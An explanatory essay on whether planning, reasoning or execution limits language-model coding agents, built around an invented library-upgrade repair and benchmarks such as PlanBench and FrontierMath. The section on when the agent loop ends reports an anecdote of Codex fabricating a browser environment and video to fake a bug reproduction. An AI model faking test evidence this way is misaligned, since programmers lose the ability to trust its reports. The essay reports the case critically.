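# Planning and troubleshooting in language model agents, and why people still carry coding tasks through

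## Code completion, agents and the work left to people

A large language model is a program that continues text. After training on a vast amount of writing, including public source code, it can write code on request. Programmers use these models in two main ways. A code completion tool proposes the next lines of a program while a person types, and the person accepts, runs and repairs them. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It uses a tool, for example to start a program, then reads the result and chooses what to do next. Agents now do much of the work that completion tools left to people, but people still decide what to build, step in when an agent cannot find out why something fails, and judge when the work is done. One explanation is that the models write and reason well but plan and troubleshoot badly. Testing this explanation requires clear definitions of these abilities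 and a way to tell which of them holds an agent back.

### One repair with two kinds of tool

In an invented but ordinary example, a company runs a small service that sends invoices. A programmer upgrades one of its libraries (ready-made code) from version 2 to version 3, and the service no longer starts. The screen shows an error: the library's `connect` function does not accept an argument named `timeout`. The library's makers renamed that argument in version 3. They also turned on encryption for every connection, which the company's old database cannot handle, but this second fault stays hidden until somebody fixes the first.

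With a completion tool, the programmer reads the error, opens the right file, finds the call and deletes the old argument. The tool helps only after that, by suggesting how the line might continue. GitHub (2021) launched Copilot, an early tool of this kind, to suggest whole lines or functions. According to *Your AI pair programmer*, GitHub's product page for the preview, Copilot did not test its suggestions, so the code might not even run. It also truncated source files longer than a few hundred lines and could suggest outdated uses of libraries. This last limit matters here because, if most of the public code in the training data calls version 2, the tool is likely to put `timeout` back.

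GitHub also published the results of a test in which its staff removed the bodies of well-tested Python functions and had Copilot fill them in. Copilot got 43% right on the first try and 57% when allowed ten tries. People had already decided what each function was for, what to call it and where it belonged. The test therefore measures code writing but not diagnosis, which is most of the work in the invoice repair.

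An agent starts from a single request to find out why the service won't start and fix it. It tries to start the service, reads the error, searches the code for every call to `connect`, looks up the new argument name in the release notes, edits the calls and tries again. The encryption error then appears, and the agent has to work out that this is a new fault rather than a failed repair of the old one. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes a similar sequence for a bug in a login module. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, might read several files, run the tests, edit the code, rerun the tests, fix a style error and run the tests once more before it saves the change.

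| Part of the job | With a completion tool | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Programmer | Programmer |
| Picking the steps | Programmer | Agent |
| Running the commands | Programmer | Agent, within the permissions it has |
| Reading the errors | Programmer | Agent |
| Finding the cause | Programmer | Agent, or the programmer if the agent gets stuck |
| Writing the new lines | Tool proposes, programmer accepts | Agent |
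| Deciding that the job is done | Programmer | Agent stops; programmer accepts or rejects the result |

A programmer working with a model also corrects its errors all the time, often without noticing. Matt Goldenberg made this point in December 2024, in reply to the question *Why don't we currently have AI agents?* on the forum LessWrong. When people chat with a model, he wrote, "the error correction mechanism is you", and without it agents easily get off track. Builders can have several models check one another, but he warned that the cost rises quickly.

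According to ByteByteGo, the software around the model determines when the loop ends. Vaughan (2026), in *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained*, says a turn ends only when the model issues a closing message, such as a note that it has updated the tests. The two accounts are compatible if the software stops the loop when it receives that message. Neither the message nor the end of the loop establishes that invoices are going out again. Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, describes a bug that Codex appeared to have reproduced. The agent supplied a convincing video in which a feature worked before a certain code change and failed after it. Luu repeated the test by hand and found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to produce a fake failure. This single anecdote doesn't establish how often such failures occur, but it shows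 that a programmer may have to redo a test before accepting the result.

### How an agent works

The model inside an agent still only produces text. As Huyen (2025) notes, a model without external tools can typically perform one action, and for a language model that action is generating text. A tool is a piece of ordinary software that the model can call on, for instance to read a file or run a command. The model writes a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call, and a surrounding program acts on it. That program is the scaffold, which many engineers call a harness. It works in rounds:

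1. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, the descriptions of the tools, the user's request and the record of everything so far.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a tool call or a message to the user.
3. If it produces a tool call, the scaffold checks the permissions, runs the tool and adds the output to the record.
4. The scaffold sends the longer record back to the model, and the next round begins. A closing message to the user ends the turn.

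In the invoice repair, the first tool call might start the service, and the first output would be the error message about `timeout`. That output is environment feedback, the result the agent gets back after an action, and the agent relies on it in place of a programmer watching the run. AI Hero's *Building Effective Agents*, a summary of guidance from the AI company Anthropic, includes such feedback in its definition of an agent, which gains "ground truth from the environment at each step". The guidance also allows for a hard stop, such as a maximum number of rounds, in case the agent never finishes.

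The record must fit within the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model can use in one call, input and output together. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* warns that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and exhaust the window. If each round adds 2,000 tokens to the record, a hundred rounds add 200,000. A scaffold can summarise or discard older material, but it may lose something that matters, such as an early note about the age of the company's database. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), the engineers who built the Codex scaffold learned some of their methods for managing context from bugs that users reported. The same scaffold can run different models, so researchers can in principle change either the scaffold or the model and keep the other.

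Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which programmers set the steps in advance, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. A script that always installs an upgrade, runs the tests and asks a model to summarise the failures is a workflow. The programmer chose the steps, so the script's success is little evidence that the model can plan.

Completion tools came first, with Copilot in 2021. Zvi reported in *On AutoGPT* that AutoGPT, which turned OpenAI's GPT-4 into a prototype self-directed agent, became the top project on GitHub in the spring of 2023. In the design Weng (2023) described for such systems, the language model serves as the "brain" and other components handle planning, reflection on past actions and memory. The results disappointed many who tried them. Borretti complained in *Thoughts on LLM Agents* that no agent let a programmer describe a change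 and come back an hour later to find it ready for review. According to ByteByteGo, OpenAI's engineers were by 2026 giving Codex repetitive, well-defined work such as renaming, writing tests and sorting through urgent faults. By then GitHub was also offering a Copilot kit that can plan, edit files and run commands inside other applications.

### Improvisation, reasoning, and planning or execution

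A working division of the models' abilities into three groups helps classify tasks and failures. The groups need not correspond to separate mechanisms inside a model.

Improvisation is producing a plausible next step from learned patterns, without comparing alternatives or checking the result. This is usually enough to finish a line that begins with `connect(`. Reasoning is working through intermediate steps to a conclusion before acting or answering. For example, the library now encrypts its connections, the database predates that kind of encryption, and the error arises when the two connect, so the encryption is the likely cause. Planning is deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution is carrying them out correctly. A good plan for the repair might be to reproduce the failure on a spare machine and change one thing at a time. Good execution would be to edit all fourteen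 calls to `connect`.

Troubleshooting means noticing that something failed, finding the cause by testing, repairing it and confirming the repair. It takes reasoning to propose causes, planning to choose which to test first, and execution to run the tests, so an agent that troubleshoots badly may be weak in any of the three.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani and Watts, 2025) distinguishes planning from improvisation at the scale of single tokens. A model plans if it selects a later token in advance and writes towards it; otherwise it improvises one token at a time. Nainani and Watts examined Gemma-2-2B, a small model, on MBPP, a benchmark of code-generation problems. The model switched between planning and improvisation on similar problems, and even from one token to the next. It also improvised on a poem task where earlier researchers had found that Claude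 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, planned ahead. A correct line of code therefore does not show which process produced it. Selecting a later token in advance is also very different from ordering the steps of a repair, so evidence of token-level planning does not settle whether a model can plan a repair.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) consider tasks closer in scale to a job. They define planning as deciding what steps to take and in what order, execution as carrying out those steps, and knowledge as information about the types of step and how to combine them. Their example is an agent that books a flight. The plan is to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, apply any discounts, then choose by cost and travel time. Execution is carrying out those steps for every flight on the list.

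This scheme conflicts with the three-part division in two ways. First, Sinha and colleagues treat a reasoning task as one that itself requires planning and execution, so reasoning includes the other two instead of being separate from them. This overlap has no clean solution, because when a model writes a page of thoughts before its first command, some of those thoughts are a plan. A rough test is whether the output is a conclusion, which indicates reasoning, or an order of steps, which indicates planning. Second, the three-part division has no place for knowledge. An agent that has never met version 3 does not know the new name of `timeout` and cannot work it out by logic, but it can find the name if its plan includes reading the release notes.

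The word "execution" also has two senses, and people often switch between them when arguing about agents. In the narrow sense, which Sinha and colleagues use and which is the only one used here, it means carrying out the steps of a plan correctly. In the wide sense, as when people say that somebody "executes well", it means getting the whole job done, including choosing the steps, recovering from surprises and finishing. Here that is called carrying a task through. An agent that edits fourteen calls perfectly but never discovers the encryption fault has executed its plan but has not carried the task through.

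### The bottleneck claim in four premises

The idea that planning holds language models back is about as old as the agents. Toran Bruce Richards, who developed AutoGPT, found that existing models struggle with "tasks that require long-term planning", as Fast Company Middle East reported. In December 2023, Willison (2023) quoted the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who thought "this planning piece" was visibly missing. Sia (2024) emphasized troubleshooting in *Limitations of LLM Software Agents for Source code in Physical Planning*, a talk to a Microsoft research team. Sia judged that troubleshooting and writing code for real systems was more than ten times as complicated as the academic benchmarks, and recommended studying how people troubleshoot to find parts of the work that an agent could take on.

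These remarks support a common argument, but none of them lays it out in full. It needs four premises:

1. The abilities are separable, so that an agent can be strong in one and weak in another.
2. Improvisation and reasoning are already good enough for the jobs in question.
3. Planning and troubleshooting are what limit the result.
4. Scaffolds cannot make up for the lack.

The way researchers now run experiments gives some support to separability. Sinha and colleagues give a model both the knowledge and the plan, so only execution can fail. In *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), a planner writes a solution plan in ordinary language and a coder turns it into a program. But parts that can be separated in an experiment may still depend on each other in a long job. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks for agents, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026)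 conclude that success or failure on such tasks depends on the whole pipeline, from planning and memory to training and evaluation, rather than on any single component.

The premise that reasoning is good enough looks stronger than it did. Chen and colleagues observe that leading models solve, in a single pass, problems that would have counted as research a few years ago, while the same models in an agent loop lose track of earlier decisions or declare half-finished work done. This contrast leads people to look for causes other than reasoning. A participant in the 2024 LessWrong discussion said instead that the AI "isn't smart enough and trips up a lot", and complained that nobody had published a detailed account of where it trips and why. Without such an account, it is hard to tell whether planning or reasoning is at fault, since a model that reasons well on a clean problem may reason poorly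 about a messy one, and the run will look like bad planning.

Execution is the most direct alternative to planning as an explanation of what limits agents' results. Sinha and colleagues argue that other researchers have mistaken failures of execution for failures of reasoning or planning, and they predict that even a model with a perfect plan and perfect knowledge would make errors over a long task. If they are right, an agent could know exactly how to repair the invoice service and still spoil the repair around the eleventh edit. Chen and colleagues call the distance between what a model can do in one step and what it can reliably finish the "horizon gap", and describe it as the primary bottleneck. But the gap itself still needs explaining, because its size doesn't show which ability would close it.

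The claim about scaffolds is the most open to challenge of the four. Chen and colleagues report a recurring finding that the scaffold, rather than the model, often limits how long a task an agent can complete, and that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold. But they also list dividing the credit between model and scaffold as an open measurement problem. In the AutoGPT period, Borretti watched agents go in circles, put off the real work by splitting it into ever more subgoals, or wander without result. He left the cause open too, and his possible explanations included models that were not yet good enough and scaffolds that were too general or too simple. All three patterns look like planning failures, and a better model or a better scaffold might fix any of them.

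### What would show a bottleneck

An agent's bottleneck is the ability that would raise its success rate most if that ability alone became perfect. If $S$ is the share of jobs the agent completes now, and $S_i$ is the share it would complete with ability $i$ perfect and everything else unchanged, then the bottleneck is the ability with the largest gain, $S_i - S$.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the definition. Suppose an agent picks a workable plan in 80% of its runs (a run is one attempt at a task) and carries out a workable plan without error half the time. If it never repairs a mistake, it succeeds in 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, of runs. Perfect planning would raise that to 50% and perfect execution to 80%, so execution is the bottleneck. Now suppose a new model plans equally well but executes correctly 95% of the time. It succeeds in 76% of runs. Perfect execution would add only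 4 points and perfect planning 19, so planning is now the bottleneck, even though it hasn't become worse. A diagnosis that was right in 2023 may therefore be wrong for a later model.

An agent that can troubleshoot may have no single bottleneck. If the first agent could repair half of its execution errors, it would succeed in 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 60%, of runs. Perfect execution would raise this to 80%, and so would perfect troubleshooting, because each would remove the same losses. It then makes sense to work on whichever is easier to improve.

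The best evidence comes from experiments that change one ability and keep the rest fixed. Researchers can give an agent a correct plan and see how many more tasks it completes, or tell it the true cause of a fault and see whether it can repair it. They can also improve one component. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) tests a system in which a model declares one of four kinds of plan (predefined, sequential, hierarchical or search) and a program matched to that kind, called an executor, runs it. The paper compares this system with Plan+ReAct, a standard setup in which the agent writes a plan and then alternates between thoughts and actions. The matched executors raised the success rate from 0.48 to 0.92 on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in text, and from 0.36 to 0.44 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source software.

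The result on the household tasks is close to what we would expect if execution were the bottleneck. On the software tasks, the gain is 8 points, and more than half of the faults stayed unrepaired. The benchmark is also an uncertain measure, since Chen and colleagues cite research in which a substantial share of reported SWE-bench successes came from weak tests or leaked training data. Because the executors are parts of a scaffold, the experiment counts against the premise that scaffolds cannot make up for what a model lacks, at least for execution. The models still did not reliably choose the best kind of plan for a task.

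Counting the mistakes in failed runs gives weaker evidence. Even if 60% of failures begin with a bad plan, better plans would not necessarily have saved those runs, because the agent might have failed later anyway.

The fact that people still do a certain part of the work is even weaker evidence that agents can't do it. People may keep it because the agent lacks the ability, but also because it lacks information or permission, or because someone has to answer for the outcome. The company in the example may intend to retire its old database next month, in which case the right repair is to go back to version 2 and wait. If only the programmer knows this, or if company rules forbid agents to touch the database, even an agent that planned perfectly would have to stop and ask.

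## Improvisation and reasoning

The bottleneck claim assumes that language models already improvise and reason well enough, and that their difficulties start with planning. Improvisation and reasoning come largely from different kinds of training, which helps explain where each is reliable.

### Why next-token training produces improvisation

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* explains how developers set those numbers. They feed the network a stretch of text with the last word missing, and the network outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the word "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program then adjusts the numbers to make the actual next word more probable.

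For a text made of the tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$, this training reduces the quantity

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which is small when the model gave each actual token a high probability. Nothing in the sum depends on whether a program runs. Suppose that nine in ten of the training programs that look like the invoice service call `connect` with the old argument `timeout`, and one in ten uses the new name. The probabilities that make $L$ smallest are then 0.9 and 0.1. The model learns how common each version is, even if all nine of the common programs would crash with version 3 of the library. Surrounding text can shift these odds. A line that requires version 3 should make the new name more probable, provided that the training data held enough files of that sort.

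The software writes by improvising, in the sense defined earlier. It picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each token fits what comes before it, so the result is fluent, but the procedure has no step for comparing two finished lines or testing either.

Code completion suits this way of writing. The surrounding code fixes the variable names, the language and often the purpose of the line, so few continuations are plausible. A programmer also reads each proposal at once and can reject it with a keystroke. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that reading a proposal takes 2 seconds, typing the line by hand takes 20, and the tool is right four times in ten. It saves 0.4 × 20 − 2, or 6 seconds per line on average, although most of its proposals are wrong. An agent with the same success rate would do badly, because it acts on its own lines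 and builds the next step on them.

### Suchman's defence of improvisation

*Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) argues that people improvise even when they have a plan. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, published the thesis as a book of the same title in 1987. It opens with a contrast, taken from earlier anthropologists, between two ways of crossing the open sea. A European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it. If something unexpected happens, he must change the plan before he responds. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, starts with a destination and steers by the wind, waves, current and stars as he finds them. He can point to the destination at any moment but cannot describe his course.

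Suchman claims that all purposeful action is at bottom like the Trukese navigator's, however much planning comes before it. Plans are vague because nobody can foresee the circumstances in which they will apply. She compares a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can look at the terrain too. In her 1987 book, she concludes that "it is wrong to imagine plans as controlling actions", in a passage that opens a lecture note in Svein's *Planmessighet og hverdagsliv* (2023). Plans still help, as in Suchman's example of a canoe in rapids, quoted in Buteau's *Lessons from Lucy Suchman*, where the plan is meant to orient the canoeist and not to get the canoe through.

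Suchman's main case was a large Xerox photocopier. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, she recalls that customers found it too complicated, and her colleagues set out to build a computerised adviser for it that encoded the user's goals and plans. She filmed people trying to use the copier. The machine could detect only actions that changed its own state, so it missed most of what users were doing and why. An agent has a similar handicap when its tools return little information. A sound plan for the invoice repair does not help much if the agent cannot read the database's log.

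Unlike a completion tool, though, the navigator constantly checks his position against his destination. An agent can come closer to this because it receives feedback in every round. Fixing the problem named in each error would get it past `timeout` and as far as the encryption fault. Where feedback is quick and mistakes do little harm, improvising may work better than following a detailed plan based on wrong guesses. It is a poor method when a step cannot be undone, such as converting the company's only copy of its database to a new format.

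Suchman also says that people shift from improvising to deliberating when smooth activity breaks down. They inspect the equipment, work out what follows from what, and try to get going again. This is close to troubleshooting, so her account fits the idea that the difficult part of a job begins when fluent action fails. Her evidence is about people, however, so it cannot establish how well a model handles such a breakdown.

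### What reasoning adds

A reasoning model writes intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its answer. The network does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, and *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites the sceptical argument that such a system can't do principled reasoning on its own. A chain of thought partly answers this argument, because each intermediate result the model writes down becomes input for every later token. The text serves as working memory, and a longer chain means more computation. Written steps also help a model execute more of a long task correctly, although the dispute over the *Illusion of Thinking* puzzles leaves open how to interpret its failures on very long tasks.

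Next-token training produces some reasoning ability, since textbooks and forum posts contain worked solutions. Developers strengthen it with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes many attempts at one problem, the checker gives each attempt a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. A simple version weights each attempt by $r_i - \bar{r}$, where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Unlike next-token training, which rewards agreement with existing text, this method rewards a correct answer even if the model reaches it in a way that may not appear in any book.

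The method has two weaknesses for software work. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method also needs someone to supply the checker. A test suite can confirm that the invoice service starts, but no automatic check would reward an agent for guessing that the company means to retire its database next month.

Reasoning also lets the model compare candidates and reject some. Generating more candidates helps less than it would if each try were independent. In GitHub's 2021 test, Copilot's share of correct functions rose from 43% on the first try to only 57% within ten tries. With an independent 43% chance on every try, it would have solved $1 - 0.57^{10}$, or 99.6%, of the functions, so it must have kept failing on the same hard ones. A model that reasons can use its reasons for rejecting one candidate when it writes the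 next. Whether it can spot its own mistakes without outside feedback is a separate question about troubleshooting.

Recall and reasoning can produce the same repair. Suppose the invoice service contains this Python function:

```python
def add_line(item, lines=[]):
    lines.append(item)
    return lines
```

Suppose a Python function bills the first customer correctly but also charges the second customer for the first one's purchase. The cause is an empty list used as a default value, a well-known mistake in Python. The standard patch, which is common in public code, is to make the default `None` and create a new list inside the function. A model that has seen this patch often enough can write it from recall, without working out what went wrong.

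The other way is to trace the value of `lines`. Python creates the default list once, when it defines the function. The call `add_line("hosting")` adds "hosting" to that list. The call `add_line("support")` then adds "support" to the same list, which now holds both items. Each call needs a new list, which leads to the same patch.

The difference appears when the bug changes a little. Suppose the function already has the standard patch, but another part of the program passes it one shared list for every customer. The symptom is the same, so a model relying on recall would suggest the patch again, but tracing would still lead to the shared list. Researchers can separate the two abilities by testing a model on unfamiliar problems. The Yale Review reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which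 strongly suggests that it had seen the earlier problems. In Communications of the ACM, Subbarao Kambhampati uses a similar test to argue that models retrieve plans approximately instead of making them.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

So far improvisation has meant writing without a chain of thought, but a model might do some planning inside the network without writing it down. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) looked for such planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

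To test whether the model improvised its rhymes, the researchers traced "features", patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to recognisable ideas. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to write most of that line without a planned ending, then pick a word that rhymed and made sense.

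The features' activity could have been a side effect, so the researchers also tested what happened when they changed it. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the earlier words to fit. When they inserted a feature for an unrelated word, such as "green", the model often wrote a line ending in that word. It did so 70% of the time across a random sample of 25 poems. In the carrot couplet, the intervention worked only when applied at the line break. The planned word also influenced the choice of "like" earlier in the line, since a comparison is a convenient way to connect hunger to a rabbit.

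This is good evidence that the model had chosen a goal and written towards it. It is less certain how often the model does this. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, they could not tell whether the model had not planned or their tool had missed the planning. They used the tool to study a simplified copy of the network, and it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

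Maar and colleagues describe that evidence as a small number of persuasive examples from one closed model. They tested 23 openly available models with a simpler method. They computed the average difference in a network's activity between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added that difference at a single token near the end of the first line. In one case, this changed the second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In a second test, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the missing word. Every model restored the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, so the words in the middle were already leading up to it.

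Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal and occurs in models with as few as one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers). This seems to conflict with Nainani and Watts's finding that the small model Gemma-2-2B improvised on a rhyming task. Maar and colleagues tested other models in the same Gemma 2 family. However, the two groups used different tests, and a network may contain information about the coming rhyme without meeting a stricter standard for planning.

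Lindsey and colleagues also found unwritten reasoning in a prompt much like a code completion. Given `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 27, and the trace suggested that it had computed 9 as an intermediate result without writing it down. A model's written explanation can also fail to match its computation. Asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described carrying the one, but one pathway had estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit.

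So improvising and planning differ in degree, and a chain of thought does not reliably show which one took place. But the plan in the couplet covered only the last word of one line, which is still far from ordering the steps of a repair.

### How good reasoning is on self-contained problems

The strongest evidence that models reason well enough comes from mathematics. The research institute Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a collection of original problems by expert mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that experts can need weeks to solve one of these problems, and it gives the score for GPT-5 Pro. The score for GPT-5.4 Pro comes from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The first and last rows below come from *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位).

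| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | Original | About 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Corrected | 97.6% |

Astra then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer be used to distinguish between the best models.

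The first and last rows are not strictly comparable. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the institute corrected 12 Tier 4 problems in June 2026 and removed another 7, leaving 43 of the original 50. The faulty problems could have lowered the early scores, but not by much. The launch score amounts to two or three correct answers. Even if all 19 faulty problems had been impossible to answer correctly, excluding them would raise that score to only about 10% of the remaining 30 or so, so most of the rise must have another cause.

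OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, so there is an obvious concern that answers leaked to its models. On the original Tier 4, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch used for scoring. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had held back. With so few problems the difference isn't statistically significant, but for that model at least, it is the opposite of what leaked answers would be expected to produce.

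Even on self-contained problems, the best systems can still fail. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and asked five AI systems to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra scored 3%, or about two conjectures, and the other four systems scored zero. Mathematicians have not settled these conjectures either, so the result marks an upper limit on reasoning and is little evidence of whether models reason well enough to repair an invoice service.

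The greater obstacle to applying the mathematics scores to software is how much a FrontierMath problem gives the solver. Its statement is fixed and contains every fact particular to the problem, so the solver needs to add only general mathematical knowledge. The problem also has a definite end. Epoch tells the model what type of answer to submit, provides a tool for running calculations, and awards one point for a correct answer and none otherwise. The model cannot damage anything by trying a wrong approach. Epoch also recommends starting with a high-level plan, considering different approaches and verifying the answer, so a high score reflects some planning, but only within a single, well-defined problem.

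In the invoice repair, none of the error messages about `timeout` include the database's age, so the agent has to discover that it matters. The programmer may change the request after seeing what the repair involves. The service may also start but still send wrong invoices, so the agent needs to decide what counts as finished. Someone who wrote all this down, with the versions, the encryption requirement and the test to pass, would make the repair much more like a FrontierMath problem, but would already have done much of the work of the repair.

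Real jobs also contain facts that don't matter. The Yale Review describes an experiment in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190 whatever their size, yet in 2025 all the models in the test did substantially worse on such versions than on the originals. Those models are now old, and the newest may do better. But a code repository contains thousands of such details, and reasoning about a fault includes working out which ones matter.

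Current scores in mathematics and software do not rise together either. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compares models on Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Astra has the record for mathematics, at 170, but it scores 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. The three-point gap is small and could be due to differences in training. Still, if mathematical reasoning were what limited these models on software, the model with the top mathematics score should lead in software too.

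## Planning: choosing the steps

An agent can reason correctly about every fault in the invoice service and still make its repairs in an order that breaks something. Automated planning, a branch of computer science much older than language models, studies how to order steps to reach a goal. Its researchers have programs that find plans and programs that check them, so they can grade a model's plan without relying on human judgment. Most of the dispute over whether language models can plan concerns such tests.

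### Facts, actions and a goal

The simplest kind of problem, known as classical planning, describes the world as a set of facts. A state $s$ is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, define each action $a$ by its preconditions $\text{pre}(a)$, which must be true before the action can happen, and its effects. The effects are the facts it makes true, $\text{add}(a)$, and the facts it makes false, $\text{del}(a)$. If every fact in $\text{pre}(a)$ is true in $s$, the action leads to the new state

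$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a).$$

Their example comes from Blocksworld, a toy world where a hand stacks blocks on a table. To put a block down, the hand must be holding it. Afterwards the block is on the table with nothing on top of it, the hand is empty, and "the hand is holding the block" is no longer true.

A planning problem consists of the available actions, a starting state and a goal $G$, the set of facts that should become true. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action's preconditions hold when that action is taken and every fact in $G$ is true at the end. A program can check this by going through the plan once. Finding a valid plan generally takes a search, and the number of states grows quickly with the number of objects. Three blocks can stand on a table in 13 different arrangements, five in 501 and ten in almost 59 million.

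### The Sussman anomaly

The Sussman anomaly, named after computer scientist Gerald Sussman, is a planning problem with only three blocks. Block C is on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A robot hand can move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it.

The goal has two halves, and if the hand achieves one and then the other, it has to undo whichever it achieved first. Suppose it puts A on B first. It moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then it has to take A off again to move B onto C. If it puts B on C first, it can make that move at once, but C is still on A. To free A, it has to take B off C and then C off A.

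The solution begins with a move that completes neither half:

1. Move C from A to the table.
2. Move B onto C.
3. Move A onto B.

The invoice repair has a similar trap if the company wants the service running and its connections encrypted. Turning encryption off would get the service running, but turning it back on to meet the second goal would make the service fail again. Replacing the old database first avoids this, although that step alone achieves neither goal.

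### PlanBench and the disguised blocks

PlanBench includes 600 Blocksworld problems, most of which a person could solve on paper. Each prompt gives the rules in English, a solved example and a new problem, and a program checks whether the model's plan is valid. InstructGPT-3, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, solved 6.8% of the problems, and GPT-4 solved 34.3%.

In a related test, GPT-4 was given a sequence of actions and only had to predict the resulting state. It was right 31.8% of the time. Since GPT-4 didn't have to choose any steps, the low score suggests that part of its trouble with planning was keeping track of what each action changes.

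The benchmark also has a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the same problems but replaces the names of actions and facts with misleading words. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) adapts the idea from an earlier Mystery domain by Drew McDermott. The prompt still defines every action, so the substitution makes no difference to an ordinary planning program. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, report that GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the ordinary problems but only 4.3% of the Mystery ones. The best model without special training for reasoning, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, but no such model reached 5% on the Mystery ones. Even when the prompt explained how to translate the misleading words back, GPT-4 solved only 10%.

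### Approximate retrieval and an external checker

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, explains these results as "approximate retrieval". On this view, a model trained on many plans produces something similar to the ones that fit the prompt, so disguising the words makes the prompt harder to match to those plans.

In his 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, he also explains why other researchers thought that models could plan. Planning requires knowing the possible actions and assembling them into a sequence that works despite their interactions. A model's wedding plan can show plenty of knowledge about the actions, and because nobody runs the plan through a checker, it is easy to assume that the sequence works too. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, add that models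 guessed more valid plans when the researchers relaxed the rules so that actions no longer interfered with one another. Such interference makes the three-block problem awkward.

The fall in scores under disguise does not prove retrieval, though, because ordinary words carry information about what actions do, and a person would also find the disguised problems harder. It is more damaging that the scores fell almost to zero even though the prompt still contained all the rules.

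In Kambhampati's remedy, LLM-Modulo, the model proposes a plan and external programs check it against a formal description of the actions. If they find an error, they report it to the model in a new prompt, and the model tries again. The system outputs only plans that pass, so its plans are valid if the formal description is right. But it may never find a plan, because the checkers can only choose among the model's proposals. According to Valmeekam and colleagues, an earlier system of this type solved 82% of a set of Blocksworld problems and 70% of problems in Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages.

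Kambhampati and colleagues found that having a model check its own answers made results worse in a task related to planning. They asked GPT-4 to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour. GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. When it criticised its own answers, it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended with a wrong one. By contrast, *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, a 2025 paper, reports "impressive results" from self-criticism on a disguised version of Blocksworld.

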